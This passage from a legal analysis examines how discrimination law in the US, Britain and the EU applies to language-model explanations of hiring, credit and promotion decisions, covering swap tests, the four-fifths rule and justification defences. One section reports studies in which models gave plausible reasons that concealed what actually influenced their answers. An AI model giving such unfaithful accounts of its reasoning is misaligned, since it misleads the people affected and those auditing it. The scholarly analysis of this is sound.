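In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the label's clearest effect was on whether Claude added a disclaimer. In letters rejecting law school applicants, Claude sometimes assured them that the school had not considered their race or gender. It did this for 38% of non-white applicants, including 60% of Hispanic applicants, and for 12% of White applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as White and changed nothing else in their files, the share fell from 38% to 10%.

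So the race label caused the disclaimers, but it is doubtful that a disclaimer is worse treatment. The disclaimers were accurate, because the predictive model did not use race or gender. Some applicants would find them reassuring, and others would wonder why the school had mentioned their race.

The stronger complaint is that the letters to non-white applicants left out more. Each letter was limited to 250 words and could mention up to three details beyond the main reasons. The study's percentages imply that the 50 letters to White applicants mentioned 39 of these details, while the 50 letters to non-white applicants mentioned 22. That is about one detail fewer in every three letters. When the prompt withheld race and gender, the letters to the same non-white applicants mentioned 42, so their files do not seem to explain the gap.

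The disclaimers explain only roughly 5 of the 17 missing details. Letters with a disclaimer mentioned about 0.4 fewer details than letters without one, and non-white applicants received 13 more disclaimers. A claimant would want to know whether changing the group label also restores the other details. If it does, she can show that she received less information about her own application because of her race, which is a much stronger claim than one about an unwanted reassurance.

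Sex is just as clearly the cause of the difference in tone towards boys. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys, the sentiment score of GPT-4.1's letters about remedial classes fell from 0.44 to 0.36, about the level for the real boys. When the prompt withheld sex, the gap between the sexes was no longer significant. But changing one in every 25 of the words that the score counts from positive to negative would produce a fall of that size, so a court could accept that sex caused the difference and still find that no boy suffered a disadvantage.

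The bad-health label led GPT-4o mini to make false remarks about students' poor health. These remarks are easier to describe as less favourable treatment than the disclaimers or the tone.

### Whether American law requires a motive

Title VII forbids treating people worse "because of" a protected trait. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test for this as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A Georgia county had dismissed Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker, soon after he joined a gay softball league. The Court reasoned that an employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, has dismissed him because of his sex. An auditor runs almost the same test by changing only the name or group label in a prompt and checking whether the model's text changes.

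However, the employers in *Bostock* knew whom they were dismissing and why. The opinion repeatedly refers to employers who intentionally discriminate, and in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) the Court had called proof of a discriminatory motive "critical" to a disparate treatment claim. Latoya's employer can say that a model has no motive and that no manager knew it reacted to names. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, note that American law requires either intentional discrimination or an explicit classification by the protected trait. Most scholars have therefore assumed that a company avoids disparate treatment by leaving protected traits out of its model and not choosing other inputs to harm a group.

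The claimant can reply that, under *Teamsters*, courts can sometimes infer the motive from the mere fact of different treatment. The motive also doesn't have to be hostile. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Court held that this was still disparate treatment because the policy explicitly classified workers by sex.

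An employer that writes applicants' race or sex into the prompt is in a weak position after *Johnson Controls*, because it supplied the classification itself. An employer that passes on résumés with names at the top has a better argument, since nobody chose a rule about race. That argument weakens if its managers have seen an audit showing the disparity and kept using the system. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court held that a legislature does not intend to harm women merely because it knows that a neutral rule will do so. The managers might cite that case, but a system that writes less when it sees a Black name is not applying a neutral rule.

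The Supreme Court has not decided whether an unexplained difference in a model's output based on a name is enough to prove disparate treatment. A claimant should therefore find out when the employer learned of the difference and what it did next.

### Why motive matters less in Britain and the EU

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), Mr and Mrs James, both aged 61, went to a public swimming pool. The council let people of state pension age in free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James got in free and Mr James paid 75 pence. The council only wanted to help people living on pensions. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the charge was direct discrimination regardless of the council's motive, because Mr James would have swum for free but for his sex.

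In Britain, direct discrimination doesn't require the decision-maker to be aware of the bias either. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, points out that someone who loses out because of a manager's implicit bias has a direct discrimination claim, and cites the UK Supreme Court's 2009 decision about admissions to JFS, a Jewish school in London. She adds that EU courts have not recognised this as explicitly. In 2018, the British government held that the Equality Act already covered both direct and indirect discrimination by algorithms.

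Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth build on this in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), arguing that some biases in widely used algorithms could be direct discrimination. They therefore consider it legally mistaken and undesirable to treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, as most legal writers had done. If they are right, a company usually cannot justify such a bias, however accurate or useful its system is.

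In the later paper, Weerts and colleagues divide direct discrimination into two types, inherent and subjective. It is inherent when the decision rests on a criterion inextricably linked to a protected trait, and subjective when the trait influences someone's thinking, consciously or not. They doubt the subjective type can easily be applied to machines, because judges have developed it intuitively, by asking why a particular person acted as they did.

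A swap test may help show the reason for the treatment. A tribunal can order an expert to rerun the model with only the group label changed, but it cannot rerun a manager's decision with a different name on the form. If the text is reliably worse with the label "Black" than without it, the tribunal has better evidence of the reason than it usually gets when a person made the decision.

A British employer still has a serious argument if an unbiased manager made the decision after reading the model's text. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), an insurance company ended the contract of a doctor in her seventies after a senior manager read colleagues' reports about her work. The Court of Appeal held that a manager who innocently relies on a biased report does not discriminate, so the claimant must base her claim on what the report's author did. A language model is not an employee, so there may be no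 such author to blame. Latoya could answer that she is complaining about the text, which the employer itself produced by running the model. No leading British case has tested this answer.

### Proxies for a protected trait

A model that isn't given a group label may still respond to an input that stands in for it. Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for whether this is inherent direct discrimination. The first, proxy capacity, is whether the input is inextricably linked to the protected trait. The second, proxy use, is whether the model uses that input in a way that treats someone worse.

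Pregnancy is the classic example of a feature with the capacity to reveal a protected characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to employ a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. A postcode in a segregated city can also reveal ethnicity, but usually less completely. Even when a feature reveals group membership, the model may not use it. For example, a résumé might mention maternity leave without this affecting the explanation. An auditor can test this by deleting the reference, running the model again and seeing whether the text changes.

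The New Jersey bank's treatment of career breaks would probably fail the capacity test, because men take them too. If its model instead gave a one-line explanation to anyone whose file mentioned maternity leave, the women would have a good argument in Europe that this was direct discrimination, even if nobody at the bank intended it.

American credit law now takes a narrower approach. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) permits neutral criteria unless they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait. Under this wording, even a perfect proxy is lawful if the model found it without help and nobody meant to exploit it. The word "applied" may help claimants, because a lender that learns that a criterion excludes a group and keeps it for that reason has applied it with the forbidden intention,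 even if the original design was innocent.

During the consultation, consumer groups objected that intent is especially hard to prove with AI models. The CFPB answered that lenders remain liable for neutral policies that are "proxies or pretexts", and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice. An industry commenter asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment. The CFPB declined and left that question to the courts, so a borrower can still offer an audit as evidence of intent.

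The best evidence would be the bank's own documents, such as its instructions to the model, the vendor's test results, and emails about why the bank kept an input. The bank would find it hard to give an innocent explanation for a system prompt that asks for brief replies to applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

### How courts use a false reason

Employers rarely admit to discrimination, so claimants often try to prove it indirectly by discrediting the reason the employer gave. American courts use a framework from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). A rejected applicant makes a prima facie case by showing, for example, that she was qualified and that the employer kept seeking applicants after rejecting her. The employer must then state a lawful reason, but does not have to prove it. The applicant can still win by proving that the reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides discrimination.

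In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), a unanimous Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from a prima facie case together with enough evidence to disbelieve the employer's stated reason. Sanderson Plumbing said it fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, because he had kept poor attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that the records were accurate and testified that a director had called him "too damn old" for the job. A jury found for him, an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court restored it. A jury doesn't have to infer discrimination in such cases, and sometimes the rest of the evidence will make that inference unreasonable.

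In the EU, the employer has more to prove, because once the burden of proof has shifted, it must show that it did not discriminate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) shows what can help shift that burden. Galina Meister, a Russian engineer born in 1961, applied twice to a German company for essentially the same software developer job. The company rejected her both times without an interview or a reason, and refused to show her the successful candidate's file. She had no right to the file, but the German court could consider the company's refusal to disclose information, its failure to interview her, and the fact that it did not dispute her qualifications. National law may also allow statistics as evidence.

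*Danfoss* (1989) is helpful where a company cannot explain its own model. In that case, a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that nobody could tell why some people earned more. The Court held that if women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. If a good swap test shows a difference in the output of an employer's model, an applicant could argue by analogy that the employer should have to explain it, because the employer holds the prompts and logs.

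British law also shifts the burden of proof, under section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010*, but a difference in race and a difference in treatment are not enough to shift it. The Court of Appeal required something more in *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), and a swap test may well supply it. An employer's silence is less useful to claimants, because a tribunal may draw an adverse inference from it but does not have to. The UK Supreme Court held this in *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021), where the employer did not call as witnesses the managers who had rejected a postman's many job applications.

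### Whether models state their real reasons

These rules assume that an organisation knows why it acted and can choose to tell the truth. Researchers have doubted for some time that this holds for language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then picked "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Only one of 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the pattern.

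Later models were only slightly more likely to disclose what had influenced their answers. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged planted hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

The experiments in *Biases in the Blind Spot* are closer to a discrimination case. An automated system made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and seven models released in 2025 decided both. The researchers counted a bias as unstated if it significantly shifted the decisions and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

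Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debt an insurmountable problem in one version and said good credit outweighed the debt in the other. Both explanations described the debt accurately, so checking the facts would not have exposed the unequal treatment.

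All 43 unstated gender and race effects in the study favoured women or minority groups, so the people with a claim would have been men and White applicants. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof.

A model that mentions race isn't necessarily using it to make its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, Grok often noted the applicant's background and called it irrelevant. A claimant could quote such a remark as evidence of bias, or a lender as evidence of fairness, but neither could tell from the remark alone whether race had changed the decision. One limitation of the study is that it used another language model to judge whether an explanation cited a factor, and that model agreed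 with human reviewers 84% of the time.

### What a false reason from a model can prove

The inference in *Reeves* from a false explanation to discrimination works because employers with an innocent reason usually give it. Language models often give false reasons even when there is no discrimination to conceal. The small models that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested presented 51–59% of the facts in people's favour as drawbacks, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some letters to students who had never failed a class included the line "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". These errors could occur without sex or age having any influence.

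We can show the difference with odds:

New odds of discrimination = old odds × (chance of a false reason if there was discrimination ÷ chance of a false reason if there was not)

Suppose the other evidence suggests a 20% chance of discrimination, so about 20 of every 100 similar cases would involve it. A human manager might give a false reason 60% of the time when hiding discrimination and 10% of the time otherwise. That makes 12 false reasons in the 20 discriminatory cases and 8 in the other 80, so a false reason raises the chance of discrimination to 60%. If a model gives false reasons 60% of the time after discrimination and 50% of the time otherwise, the counts are 12 and 40, and a false reason raises the chance to only about 23%. These figures are invented, but an auditor could estimate the model's general error rate by checking a sample of its explanations against the records.

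American courts often treat an employer's shifting explanations as a sign of pretext. But a language model may produce a different reason each time someone asks, so two inconsistent letters are weak evidence of pretext unless the inconsistency is more common for one group.

If a European employer has the burden of proof and relies on the model's explanation, showing that the explanation is false can still defeat its defence. In the United States, the claimant must also persuade the jury that the real reason was her race or sex. A false explanation is much more persuasive evidence of that when combined with a swap test, especially if the model gives the false reason under Latoya's name but not under Todd's.

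It also matters who put the reason forward. Suppose a manager rejected Latoya, asked a model for plausible grounds, and then told the court that these had been the manager's own. The manager has given a false account of their own decision, and a jury can draw the inference in *Reeves* from that as usual.

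## Building the statistical case for disparate impact

GPT-4o mini misinformed more women than men about why their employer had refused them promotion, but it does not seem to have reacted to their sex. It treated a short work history as a drawback, and more of the women had one. The women's best claim would be disparate impact. To establish a prima facie case from the audit's figures, they would need to name the practice, choose the people to compare, define a favourable result, calculate the gap, test whether chance could explain it, and show that the practice caused it.

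No court has applied this test to explanations. The figures also come from a research dataset, and nobody in it lost a promotion. Van den Bulck and colleagues trained a model on survey data from private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia to predict which of them would leave their jobs, then imagined an employer that refused promotion to those likely to leave. But suppose an American company had sent its staff these texts.

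### Choosing the pool and the favourable result

The comparison should cover everyone to whom the company applied the practice. Here that means the employees it refused, since nobody else received an explanation. The statistical model flagged 125 people, and the researchers picked 100 of them, spread as evenly as possible over combinations of sex, age and health. Even sampling helps researchers study small groups, but it can distort the overall gap between women and men. A claimant should ask for all 125 texts or a random sample of them.

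The choice of comparison pool can decide a case. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban St. Louis district had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers if the city was included and 5.7% if it was not. A district that hired without regard to race would have hired about 62 Black teachers from the larger pool, or 23 from the smaller one. The city had been trying to keep its teaching staff half Black, so it may have attracted teachers who would otherwise have applied to the suburbs. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which figure was right.

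The women also need to define a favourable result. They could count an explanation as favourable if it correctly says whether the main reason helped or hurt the employee. GPT-4o mini managed this for 36.5% of women and 70.2% of men, so the women's rate was 52% of the men's. The women could instead use the average share of the three main reasons that the explanation got right. That was 56.3% for women and 72.7% for men, which puts the women's figure at 77% of the men's.

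The first measure is easier to defend, because an employee will probably act on the main reason before the others. A woman who hears that her short record counted against her may wait several years before applying again, even though the record helped her.

### The four-fifths rule

The published percentages fit the counts below. They leave out one of the 53 women, presumably because her text gave no clear direction for the main reason.

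| Direction of the main reason | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19 | 33 | 52 |
| Wrong | 33 | 14 | 47 |
| Total | 52 | 47 | 99 |

The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's:

Impact ratio = (19 ÷ 52) ÷ (33 ÷ 47) = 0.365 ÷ 0.702 = 0.52

Rounding the rates to 37% and 70% first gives 0.53.

The usual benchmark for this number is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to withdraw. Under the rule, written by the EEOC (1978) and three other agencies, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 14% of Black applicants and 20% of White ones, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold. A ratio of 0.52 is well below it. However, the rule concerns selection rates for jobs and similar opportunities. Applying it to rates of correct explanations is an analogy that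 a court could reject.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions have discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Discouragement matters for explanations because a company's later promotion rates could look equal if women who receive wrong reasons stop seeking promotion and only the most confident women still apply.

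The Guidelines do not cover age or disability. GPT-4o mini was also less accurate for younger employees, getting the main direction right for 34% of those aged 21–30, compared with 67% of older ones. Employees that young have no federal age claim in the United States, but they could bring one in Britain or the EU.

### Counting successes or counting errors

If the company switches to a better model, which gives the correct main reason to 90% of women and 96% of men, the impact ratio is 0.94, above the four-fifths threshold. But in the same explanations, 10% of women and 4% of men get a wrong reason, so women get wrong reasons 2.5 times as often.

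Judges disagreed about whether the Boston police's drug-test results were enough to make a prima facie case of disparate impact. The department used hair samples to test officers for cocaine. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive, compared with 30 of 10,835 tests on White ones. The Black group therefore tested positive nearly five times as often, though about 99% of each group passed. The trial judge compared passing rates, noted that the Black rate was at least 97% of the White rate, and rejected the officers' reliance on failure rates (Califano and Kappelman, 2012). In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit reversed the ruling that the officers had not made a prima facie case.

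The appeals court showed how the four-fifths rule can go wrong with a hypothetical police force of 500 Black and 1,200 White officers. A new policy leads the force to dismiss 90 Black officers and no White ones. The policy passes the four-fifths rule because 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs, compared with 100% of the White officers. Applying the rule to dismissals instead would flag this policy, but it would also flag one that led to the dismissal of a single Black officer and no White ones.

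For explanations, the error rate usually describes the harm better, because the complaint is that people received false reasons. But the ratio between two groups' error rates can mislead when errors are rare. An error rate of 4 in 10,000 is four times as high as 1 in 10,000, but very few people are affected. An auditor should therefore report both groups' actual rates, the difference in percentage points and the number of people who received a wrong reason.

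### Testing whether chance explains the gap

An impact ratio takes no account of how many people the auditor compared. A significance test does, and it has the further advantage of giving the same answer for successes and errors. The two-proportion z-test divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

z = (difference in rates) ÷ √[p × (1 – p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the rate for both groups together, 52 ÷ 99 = 0.525, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of women and men, 52 and 47. The denominator is about 0.1005. The difference in rates is 0.702 – 0.365 = 0.337, so z is about 3.35, which means the gap is about 3.35 standard deviations from zero. If women and men had equal chances of a correct main reason, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one in 1,200 samples.

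Courts usually look for a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations". The phrase comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, and the Supreme Court applied it to hiring in *Hazelwood* later that year. The school district's hiring of Black teachers fell more than six standard deviations short on the larger estimate of the Black teaching workforce, and less than two on the smaller one. *Hazelwood* was about intentional discrimination, but courts use the same guide in impact cases. The First Circuit pointed out that the phrase is odd, because any number greater than two or three is greater than two. Most federal courts have settled on 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value of 5%.

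The women's result passes the 5% threshold, even after a correction for the other tests the researchers ran raises the p-value from roughly 0.0008 to 0.019. The size of the gap is still uncertain because the sample is so small. The data fit a true gap of anywhere from about 15 to 52 percentage points.

Many employers refuse too few promotions for any statistical test to detect a disparity reliably. Suppose a smaller company's model gives the right main reason for refusal to 4 of 10 women and 7 of 10 men. The impact ratio is 0.57, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, shows that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The Guidelines then allow an employer or agency to consider data from a longer period, or the procedure's effects where someone else used it in the same way in similar circumstances. A vendor's other customers could supply the second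 kind of evidence.

The Boston officers combined eight years of test results. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the individual years, but over the whole period it exceeded seven standard deviations. The city objected that the police had tested many of the same people every year, so the results were not independent. The court did not resolve this because the city had barely developed the argument. A company could make the same argument more effectively about a model's explanations, since a model that misreads a woman's work history this year will probably misread it next year too. Claimants should therefore count each person once, however many explanations that person received.

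Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. If a model gives correct reasons to 95.0% of 100,000 women and 95.2% of 100,000 men, the gap is statistically significant, with a z-score of about 2.1, though few people would think it matters. The city of Boston argued that claimants should therefore also have to show that the gap is practically important. The First Circuit saw some merit in this, partly because a tiny disparity is unlikely to reveal hidden intent, but it refused to add the requirement because nobody had a workable definition of practical importance. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, had found no disparate impact in a 1991 case where the gap was statistically significant but small.

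The First Circuit's rule may help claimants less than it seems. A claimant can get past the first stage with a tiny gap, but if the employer justifies its practice, she must show that an alternative would produce an even smaller one. The court observed that this takes extensive data when the gap is already so small.

### Prompt, model or pipeline

The women also have to identify what caused the gap. The best-known statement of this requirement is in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), which concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were not White and most employees in other jobs were White. The workers relied on that contrast, but the Supreme Court held that they had to identify the particular hiring practices that caused it. Congress overturned other parts of the decision in 1991, but the Office of Legal Counsel correctly notes that Congress kept this requirement.

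The one exception in section 703(k), in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices*, is that the court may treat a decision-making process as a single practice if the claimant shows that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A memorandum that Congress adopted as the provision's official history gives the example of an employer that used minimum height and weight requirements together to measure strength.

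In a system that writes explanations, the practice could be the statistical model, the SHAP numbers, the prompt, the language model or any edits by a manager. An auditor can usually change one of these elements and rerun the rest, so a claimant will struggle to prove that they are inseparable. The exception is more likely to apply if the vendor has retired the language model, the company did not save its prompts, or managers rewrote the texts without keeping the originals.

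In the Saudi example, all five language models received the same prompt, employees and SHAP numbers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no gap in accuracy between women and men, so the choice of GPT-4o mini is a good candidate for the practice to challenge. But the researchers tried only one prompt template, and a clearer instruction might have stopped GPT-4o mini from making the mistake. It is therefore safest to describe the practice as using GPT-4o mini with this prompt to explain refusals, because "the company's use of AI" would be too vague.

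Sometimes either of two elements would cause the harm alone. Paetzold and Willborn, in *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, examine how causation becomes harder to analyse when an employer screens applicants with two or more practices. If the New Jersey bank's prompt asked for one line about anyone with a career break, and its language model would write one line about them anyway, changing only the prompt or only the model would make no difference. The bank could then say that neither caused the gap. The women's best answer is that the prompt and model work together as one practice, and they should test what happens when both change.

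The Guidelines instead tell an employer to examine each part of a multi-part procedure if the overall process has an adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that this makes the employer look for the cause, a task Title VII gives to the claimant. The claimant does have that burden at trial. But the company may be the only one with the prompts and logs, so a court would defeat many sound claims if it required the claimant to identify the cause precisely before seeing them.

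### Showing what caused the gap

Plaintiffs who identify a specific practice must also show that it caused the gap. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court called this a "robust causality requirement" and said that it keeps defendants from resorting to racial quotas. The Court took the requirement from *Wards Cove*, an employment case, so employers as well as housing providers can rely on it.

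The Dallas non-profit that won in the Supreme Court lost when the case returned to the Northern District of Texas. In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs* (2016), the district court held that the non-profit had not proved a prima facie case because it challenged how the state used its discretion over tax credits but did not isolate a specific policy that produced the pattern. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, argues that the causality requirement has led courts to assess housing policies without considering the history of segregation.

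The company in our example did not cause women's shorter careers, but that should not defeat the claim. Duke Power did not run North Carolina's segregated schools either, but its diploma requirement turned unequal schooling into unequal access to jobs. Similarly, GPT-4o mini turned a difference in experience into a difference in who received correct reasons. The company would have a stronger argument under the Office of Legal Counsel's version of the requirement, which excludes gaps caused by "external factors".

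Tenants used similar reasoning in *Louis v. SafeRent*, which the Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes. Mary Louis, a Black woman with 16 years of perfect rent payments, could not get a flat because of her score from SafeRent's tenant-screening software. The software ignored her housing voucher, although such vouchers covered about 73% of the rent on average. It ignored vouchers for applicants of every race, but Black and Hispanic people are more likely to have them. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million, so no court made a final ruling on the claim.

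The women have good evidence of causation. GPT-4o mini got the main direction wrong in 47 texts, and its mistake about one to five years' experience could account for up to 37 of them. The women could check this by excluding everyone with that much experience and recalculating the gap. If the gap nearly disappears, the mistake explains it; otherwise, something else in the files or the model is also responsible. They could then correct the mistake, rerun all the texts and measure the change directly.

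### "Particular disadvantage" in Britain and the EU

British and EU law have no four-fifths rule, and courts decide case by case what counts as a "particular disadvantage". In *Essop*, Black and minority ethnic candidates passed the promotion test at 40.3% of the White candidates' rate, and an expert put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.1%. This was enough to show a particular disadvantage, although nobody knew the reason for the gap. The women in the Saudi example have an easier task, because they can show exactly which mistake the model made.

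*Essop* does not help everyone in the disadvantaged group. The UK Supreme Court said that a candidate who failed because he did not prepare, or did not turn up, had not suffered the disadvantage the test caused. The employer can try to prove this about a particular claimant. A woman with eight years' experience whose text contained an unrelated error would therefore have a weak claim, even if women as a group did worse.

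Older EU case law demanded a large gap. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice doubted that this was enough, though it said that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. The directives have since replaced that test with one of "particular disadvantage", which the Court held in *CHEZ* need not be serious or especially obvious. The hypothetical gap between 90% and 96% might therefore be enough in Europe if it is reliable, although a court would still ask whether a wrong explanation put the women at a disadvantage at all.

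### Why the company's own records are stronger evidence than a swap test

A swap test is good evidence of disparate treatment, but it can miss disparate impact completely because it holds the file constant, and an impact case depends on differences between people's files. When Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled the younger Saudi employees as older, the share with a correct main direction fell only from 34% to 32%. Employees who really were older had correct directions about twice as often, because fewer of them had short work histories. An auditor who ran only the swap test would have missed this disparity.

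Laboratory tests also leave out much of what happens in a workplace. The company may use a different prompt or a later version of the model, its managers may correct the worst mistakes, and its female employees may have longer careers than those in the dataset. The Guidelines allow evidence from "similar circumstances elsewhere", and an outside audit fits that description better the more closely it copies the company's arrangement. A test that combines a Saudi survey with hypothetical promotions does not copy it closely.

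A vendor's own test results have a related limitation. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) points out that courts use statistical tests to assess harm a practice has already done, while developers who adopt the tests as fairness metrics use them to shape a model before release. A vendor could adjust its model until the impact ratio reached 0.8 on the test data, but the model could still fail with a customer whose employees were different.

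The company's records show what its employees actually received, but some employees may not have stated their race, and the company may have deleted the texts. Under the Guidelines, agencies may infer an adverse impact if an employer failed to keep the required data and employs unusually few people from the group. A private claimant cannot count on a judge to do the same, so she should ask early that the company preserve its texts, prompts and logs.

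The best evidence combines the two approaches. An expert runs the files of everyone the company refused through the prompt and model the company used, and compares the results with the explanations it sent. The expert then reruns the files with one element changed. The saved explanations show that the gap occurred in practice, and the reruns show what caused it.

### Whether algorithms make these claims easier

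Scholars have disagreed about whether disparate impact doctrine suits such systems. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim called it "a poor fit" for employment decisions based on data. Her main concern was the employer's defence that a practice is job related. These models find patterns that correlate with success at work, so if correlation is enough to establish that defence, almost any model can pass, including one that learned the pattern from biased or incomplete data. She wanted courts to adapt the doctrine and make employers show that their models were statistically sound.

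Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that the law fits algorithms better than it fits people. They give three reasons:

- An algorithm is consistent. It applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a manager's judgement may change with mood, tiredness or the order of the files.
- An expert can rerun it. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), female employees could not bring a nationwide class action over thousands of managers' separate decisions, because they had not shown a common way of making them. An algorithm is itself the particular practice, and a federal court has described Workday's hiring software as a "unified policy".
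- It is "flat", meaning that it is one process with defined inputs and outputs. A manager's decision mixes explicit criteria, unconscious bias and office culture, which nobody can separate.

They accept that nobody may understand how a large model reaches its output, but say this does not matter at the first stage of a claim. A claimant can run a set of applications through the model, sort the results by race or sex and run a significance test. They think few such cases succeed, because applicants don't know that an algorithm assessed them and see only their own result. They propose letting testers submit fictitious applications, making employers report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to obtain aggregate results.

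The researchers are persuasive about the part of the case that this example illustrates. No one could rerun a human manager's 99 explanations with a different manager and keep everything else the same, but the researchers did this with five language models. They are less convincing about consistency. They acknowledge that language models introduce some randomness but argue that the overall pattern stays stable. This is plausible for one model with one prompt, but less so when a harmless rewording changes the answer almost as often as changing the person's sex in the prompt does, or when the provider updates the model halfway through the year.

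Explanations are also harder to compare than hiring decisions, because everyone can agree on who got the job but someone has to judge whether an explanation was correct. If a manager made the decision and kept no record of the reasons, a claimant can rerun the language model many times and still not know which explanations were right.

Pauline Kim's concern also remains, because measuring a gap precisely does not settle what counts as a good enough reason for it. Kim and Eisler reply that a company will struggle to justify a model it cannot interpret. Whether it will depends on how much justification courts demand, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants them to demand very little.

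## Judging justifications and looking for a less discriminatory alternative

If the women who got wrong reasons from GPT-4o mini make their prima facie case, the company can still win by justifying its use of the model. It will probably argue that the model is cheap and writes letters employees can understand. Those are sensible reasons to use a language model, but much weaker reasons to use one that misinforms far more women than men if another model would give nearly everyone the right reasons.

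### What an American employer must prove

Under Title VII, the company must prove that its practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress left both phrases undefined, and courts disagree about how strict they are. Philadelphia's transit authority, for example, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which almost 60% of the men and 12% of the women managed. In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a discriminatory cutoff must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully, so the authority could not justify its cutoff just by arguing that fitter officers might be better ones. The authority later persuaded the courts that its cutoff met this standard. Some other appeals courts demand less, and the Office of Legal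 Counsel would accept any rational business purpose.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives an example of convincing evidence. Before writing the New Haven fire department's promotion exams, a consultant interviewed officers, rode with them on duty and surveyed them about their work. It then drew the written questions from sources the fire chief had approved. The Court found no genuine dispute that the exams were job related. The equivalent for an explanation generator would be to test, on the company's own files, how often its explanations match the real reasons for decisions.

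The statutory phrases suit rules that select people. If a manager reads the model's text before deciding on a promotion, the company has to show that the text helps to identify who can do the job. A text that presents a strength as a weakness makes capable people harder to identify. If the company instead sends the text as a letter after the decision, "job related" is an awkward test because the letter isn't used to select anyone. The company could argue that Congress never meant the section to cover such letters. The women could answer that the company has the burden of proof and cannot meet it for a practice unrelated to the job. Their reading fits the words better, but a judge might still reject the claim because the test fits such letters poorly.

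### Real needs and proportionate means in Europe

The European test is easier to apply to explanations because it is not limited to selection decisions. It goes back to *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), in which a German department store had excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse late afternoon and Saturday shifts. The Court of Justice held that the store could justify the exclusion if it met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and was appropriate and necessary to meet that need.

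An employer also has to prove the facts behind its aim. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an electricity company had hung its meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, too high for customers to read. The company said this prevented tampering. According to a press release from the court, it had to prove that people had tampered with meters in that district and that the risk continued. A company that defends its model by saying that employees find the letters helpful should therefore expect to produce evidence that they do.

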